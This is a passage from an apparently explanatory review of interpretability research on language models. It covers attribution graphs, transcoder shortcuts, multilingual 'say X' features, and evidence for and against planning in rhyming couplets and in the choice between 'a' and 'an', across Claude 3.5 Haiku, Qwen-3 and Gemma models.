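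"Say X" features can also promote a meaning that several languages share. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku in English, French and Chinese with "The opposite of "small" is", followed by an opening quotation mark. In each language, features for "small" and for antonyms lead to a multilingual "say large" group. Other features track the language of the quotation mark and activate "say large" features for that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts.

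English appears to be the default. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Those words depend more on the language-specific features.

The researchers could change the meaning and the language separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features turned "large" into "little" in English and "grand" into "minuscule" in French, even though the synonym features came from an English prompt. Replacing features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the word for "cold" in each language. Swapping the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The synonym swap worked only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activity on their original prompt, so it too is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

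### How attention finds the answer

The antonym circuit's graph omits an important step. The antonym features seem to influence "say large" by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues inferred this link separately. In other cases, the graph omits nearly the whole explanation.

A model should continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small attention-only models do this with induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current word and predict the word that followed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably does something similar. Its graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. But the graph doesn't include the reason attention went to that word, which is presumably that "Aunt" came before it.

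The gap is worse for multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, a feature active on text after "(B)" and a "say B" feature lead to the output. The graph shows that the model said "B" because option B was there, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They suspect that the features draw attention to the correct option, which then supplies the letter, but they describe much of this account as conjecture. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) introduced a way to break down attention computations, which the earlier method did not do.

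In both examples, the "say" feature may be labeled correctly, but it comes after the interesting part of the computation. This is less of a problem for the Dallas example, where MLPs do much of the computation, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Even within the MLPs, a graph can omit steps the model takes. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so an early feature may reproduce the result of a later step without representing that step.

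A toy network with known workings shows how this happens. It takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer compares the members of each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $e + f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they match, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and it can't compute the answer without the second-layer neuron.

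A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, then wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. For example, a single feature can detect the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ by activating only when $a - b + c - d$ is above 2. An attribution graph built from these features would run straight from the inputs to the answer. A per-layer transcoder recovered the two real steps.

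The training penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each feature's penalty from its activity and the length of its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with vectors of length $d$, the joined vector has length $d\sqrt{N}$. The joined vector for nine layers is therefore only three times as long as the vector for one, while separate features at each layer would need nine such vectors and nine activations. As a result, the penalty can be lower when an early feature writes a later result itself than when the transcoder learns the intermediate feature.

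Preliminary evidence points to the same bias in real language models. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the network.

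The two kinds of transcoder can also support different explanations of the same answer. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, it writes "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Both graphs contain features for saying forms of "sell", but only the per-layer graph also contains features that promote present-tense verbs in general. Setting these present-tense features to −0.7 times their normal activity changed "sell" to "selling", and they had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model simply memorized the text, while in the per-layer graph it seems to use ordinary grammar as well.

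The steering result favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true steps, so the cross-layer graph may be closer to the truth in this case.

The Dallas graph came from a cross-layer transcoder and still contains the "Texas" step, so the transcoder didn't collapse that route entirely. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" may be a real shortcut that the model memorized, as Lindsey and colleagues believe, or it may stand in for intermediate steps that the transcoder skipped.

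## "Say X" features in planning

In most of the examples so far, the answer was the model's next word. In a rhyming couplet, the rhyme comes at the end of the second line, and the words before it have to lead up to it. A graph for a couplet can therefore contain two kinds of feature for the same word. A planned-word feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The say "rabbit" output feature is active just before the word and raises the word's logit there.

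Planned-word features don't seem to be specialized for planning. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "green" that is active on that word in many kinds of text, including when it is misspelled. At a line break, the feature is part of a plan only because "green" hasn't appeared yet and the feature affects what the model goes on to write.

### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the circuit for this completion were at the line break, before the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the topic only at the last word.

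The path starts at the word "it", which activates features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate features then feed into the "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which promote "rabbit" as the output. Attention has to carry the plan from the line break to that position, but the graph doesn't show why the model retrieves the plan when it does.

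To test which position mattered, the researchers lowered the "rabbit" and "habit" features and raised the "green" feature at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The plan also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. In a graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison and using wording that suited the other candidate. This is better evidence of planning than the change of rhyme alone, because if the model chose its rhyme only at the last moment, suppressing "rabbit" should not remove the comparison.

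Researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it replaced "Illuminating the peaceful night" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes. One "rabbit" line that the paper lists as a success ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

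Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the planned words.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the couplet result into a definition. A model plans for a word or concept if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, more than one token ahead (forward planning).
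2. It also causes the model to write earlier text that makes the word fit (backward planning).

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from saying "Austin", the representation meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

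This is stricter than checking whether researchers can read a future word from a model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue children's stories by introducing a new animal, and trained a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to predict the animal. The probe did fairly well for some models. But when they replaced the activity at the end of one prompt with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The activity at that position contained information about the upcoming animal, but the model mostly didn't use it from there.

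### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The simplest case that could meet both conditions is the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. A typical prompt gives one completed example and then continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should output "an", because "accountant" comes next.

In Qwen-3 14B, features for accounting activate features that promote the start of the word, such as say "acc". These activate say "a/an" features, which raise the logit of "an". The planned word therefore influences the article through these output features.

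All five Qwen-3 models with feature graphs, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were right more than 80% of the time when the correct article was "a", but only the 14B model was when it was "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models' accuracy on "an" was in between. A failure to compute the answer doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors. On a similar task, in which the verb depends on a number that comes after it, they computed the number correctly but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

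Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the planning features. Setting them to zero on prompts a model had got right made the correct article less likely, and setting them to five times their normal activity on prompts it had got wrong made the correct article much more likely. Both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a plan mainly to override that default. Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

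An "accountant" feature could also raise "an" directly, if its decoder vector aligned with the unembedding vector for "an". Together with a general push towards both articles, this would be enough to produce the right answer without any say "a/an" features. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. Removing the planning features now did less damage, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Much of the effect must therefore pass through later features. Freezing blocks all later features at once, so this test can't show which of them matter. The evidence that say "a/an" features are the likely route comes from the graph.

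The experiments also don't separate planned-word features from output features. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on "is" and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had the word in at least five of its top ten texts. The "accountant" and say "acc" features both qualify, so the interventions changed them together.

Hanna and Ameisen report that models show the same pattern with "there is 1 dog left" as with "an accountant", though it is much less plausible that the model treats "is 1" as a single unit. This is their reply to the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" is just starting to write it.

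The output feature is sometimes missing from the graph. In Chinese, a measure word comes between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. On ten Chinese prompts, the graphs often had planning features for the noun and features for saying a measure word in general, but no feature for saying the specific one. Even so, swapping in another noun's planning features produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. Freezing later features cut the effect by about half. The missing "say" features may be in the transcoder's errors, or the noun features may promote some measure words directly because their meanings are close.

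### Couplets in Qwen-3

Writing a rhyming couplet may require planning over a whole line, much further ahead than choosing an article, which comes one word before its noun. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the smaller models wrote the second lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

The graphs for these couplets show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that track its length direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings over rhyme features, which help choose the last word. Amplifying the features that signal that the line is about to end made most of the models rhyme more than two words early.

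The researchers then lowered the rhyme features at the end of the first line and raised those from a different couplet. In the 8B and 14B models, the second line used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. These models often failed to rhyme even without steering, so 40% is a stronger result than it appears.

For the second condition, they removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line and let the model finish each one, still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing the steered line, but it succeeded about equally often with both. In the larger models, steering changed the earlier words more than random sampling would, but there was no strong sign that the new words suited the new rhyme better.

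### "Say X" features that are active early

A few Qwen-3 14B graphs contained something closer to a plan for a particular word. In a line ending "in the night", for example, a say "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the". Hanna and Ameisen call them possible local planning features, because they may prepare a short phrase but not a whole line.

Researchers tested "say X" features on 100 sentence fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models had no rhyme to plan for in these fragments. Steering with a say "night" feature changed a story in which a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it" into one in which she "saw a cat in the night". Steering with a say "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream". Larger models wrote the target word more often and adapted the text before it more often. But even in the 14B model, at most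 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the earlier text.

The results also depended heavily on the strength of the steering, and the direct-effect formula helps explain why. Suppose that "in" should come next with a probability of 60%, that "night" has a probability of 0.01%, and that the say "night" feature added 2 to the logit of "night" in the couplet it came from. The researchers set features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original activity. If nothing else responds, these settings add 6, 10 or 14 to the logit:

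| Strength | Added to the logit of "night" | Odds of "night" against "in" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 6,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 to 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 14 | 200 to 1 |

At higher steering strengths, the model would say "night" immediately instead of leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too hard could make a model write the target word where it didn't fit, or write nothing else.

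These features stretch the term "say X". An early say "night" feature does promote "night", but at this position that would be the wrong next word, so if the feature is useful, it must be through its effect on "in" and "the". The label correctly describes the feature's decoder vector and misses its role in the sentence. The same feature could also be a planned-word feature at one position and an ordinary output feature two words later. (The researchers' search also accepted features that had the word among their top texts, so some of the "say" features may not promote it at all.)

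### Evidence from other models and methods

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They didn't use transcoders. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations on lines with each rhyme and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single position. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. To test backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of a finished second line, then had the model fill in the ending. Models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, and after steering they chose the new rhyme at a similar rate. Steering towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye"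 also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the "grab it" couplet on Gemma-2-2B and found no planning. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final word. A feature counted as planning only if a future word was among its top promoted tokens and suppressing the feature changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the future word. On 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, this method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest. In one case, the model was about to write a comma after the name of a list it was sorting, and a feature already promoted the "1" that it would later need to sort by the second element. Suppressing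 the feature made the model close the bracket instead. But closing the bracket would remove the "1" whatever the feature represented, so this test is easier to pass than one that requires making the model write a specific new word.

Gemma-2-2B may plan less than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Maar and colleagues found backward planning in Qwen-3 models, where Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in couplets. The tests also differed, which is probably part of the reason. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering while the model chose the last word, so the steering could supply the rhyme regardless of what came before. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering before the model chose the last word, so it could infer the rhyme only from the second line.

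Both results could be true if models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words of a line. If a line ends "sun and rain" and someone removes "rain", the words "sun and" are enough to suggest it, even if the model planned nothing at the start of the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four examples to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only near the end of the second line. This resembles the circuit in Qwen-3.

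The studies also disagree about what counts as a plan. If the first line ends in "fright", the model represents the sound "-ight" at that word simply because it has read the word, so changing that representation is much like changing the prompt. Maar and colleagues count the resulting change of rhyme as evidence of forward planning, while *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) describes such models as relying on the rhyme word throughout the second line. A line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the representation there changes the rhyme, that is clearer evidence of planning.

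Ma and Rui found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a line with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. They used only five pairs of prompts, but Gemma-3-27B also stood out in Maar and colleagues' steering results. Haiku may use the last word of the first line as well as the line break, but Maar and colleagues note that the Haiku study didn't analyse activity on that word.

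Feature-based methods can also miss plans. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their rule for finding rhyme features catches only a moderate share of them. The average difference in activity between two sets of lines doesn't depend on finding the right features, but it may mix the planned word with its sound and everything else that differs between the sets.

Most of the couplet evidence from open models concerns a rhyme, whereas Haiku had features for particular words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", and could change a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.
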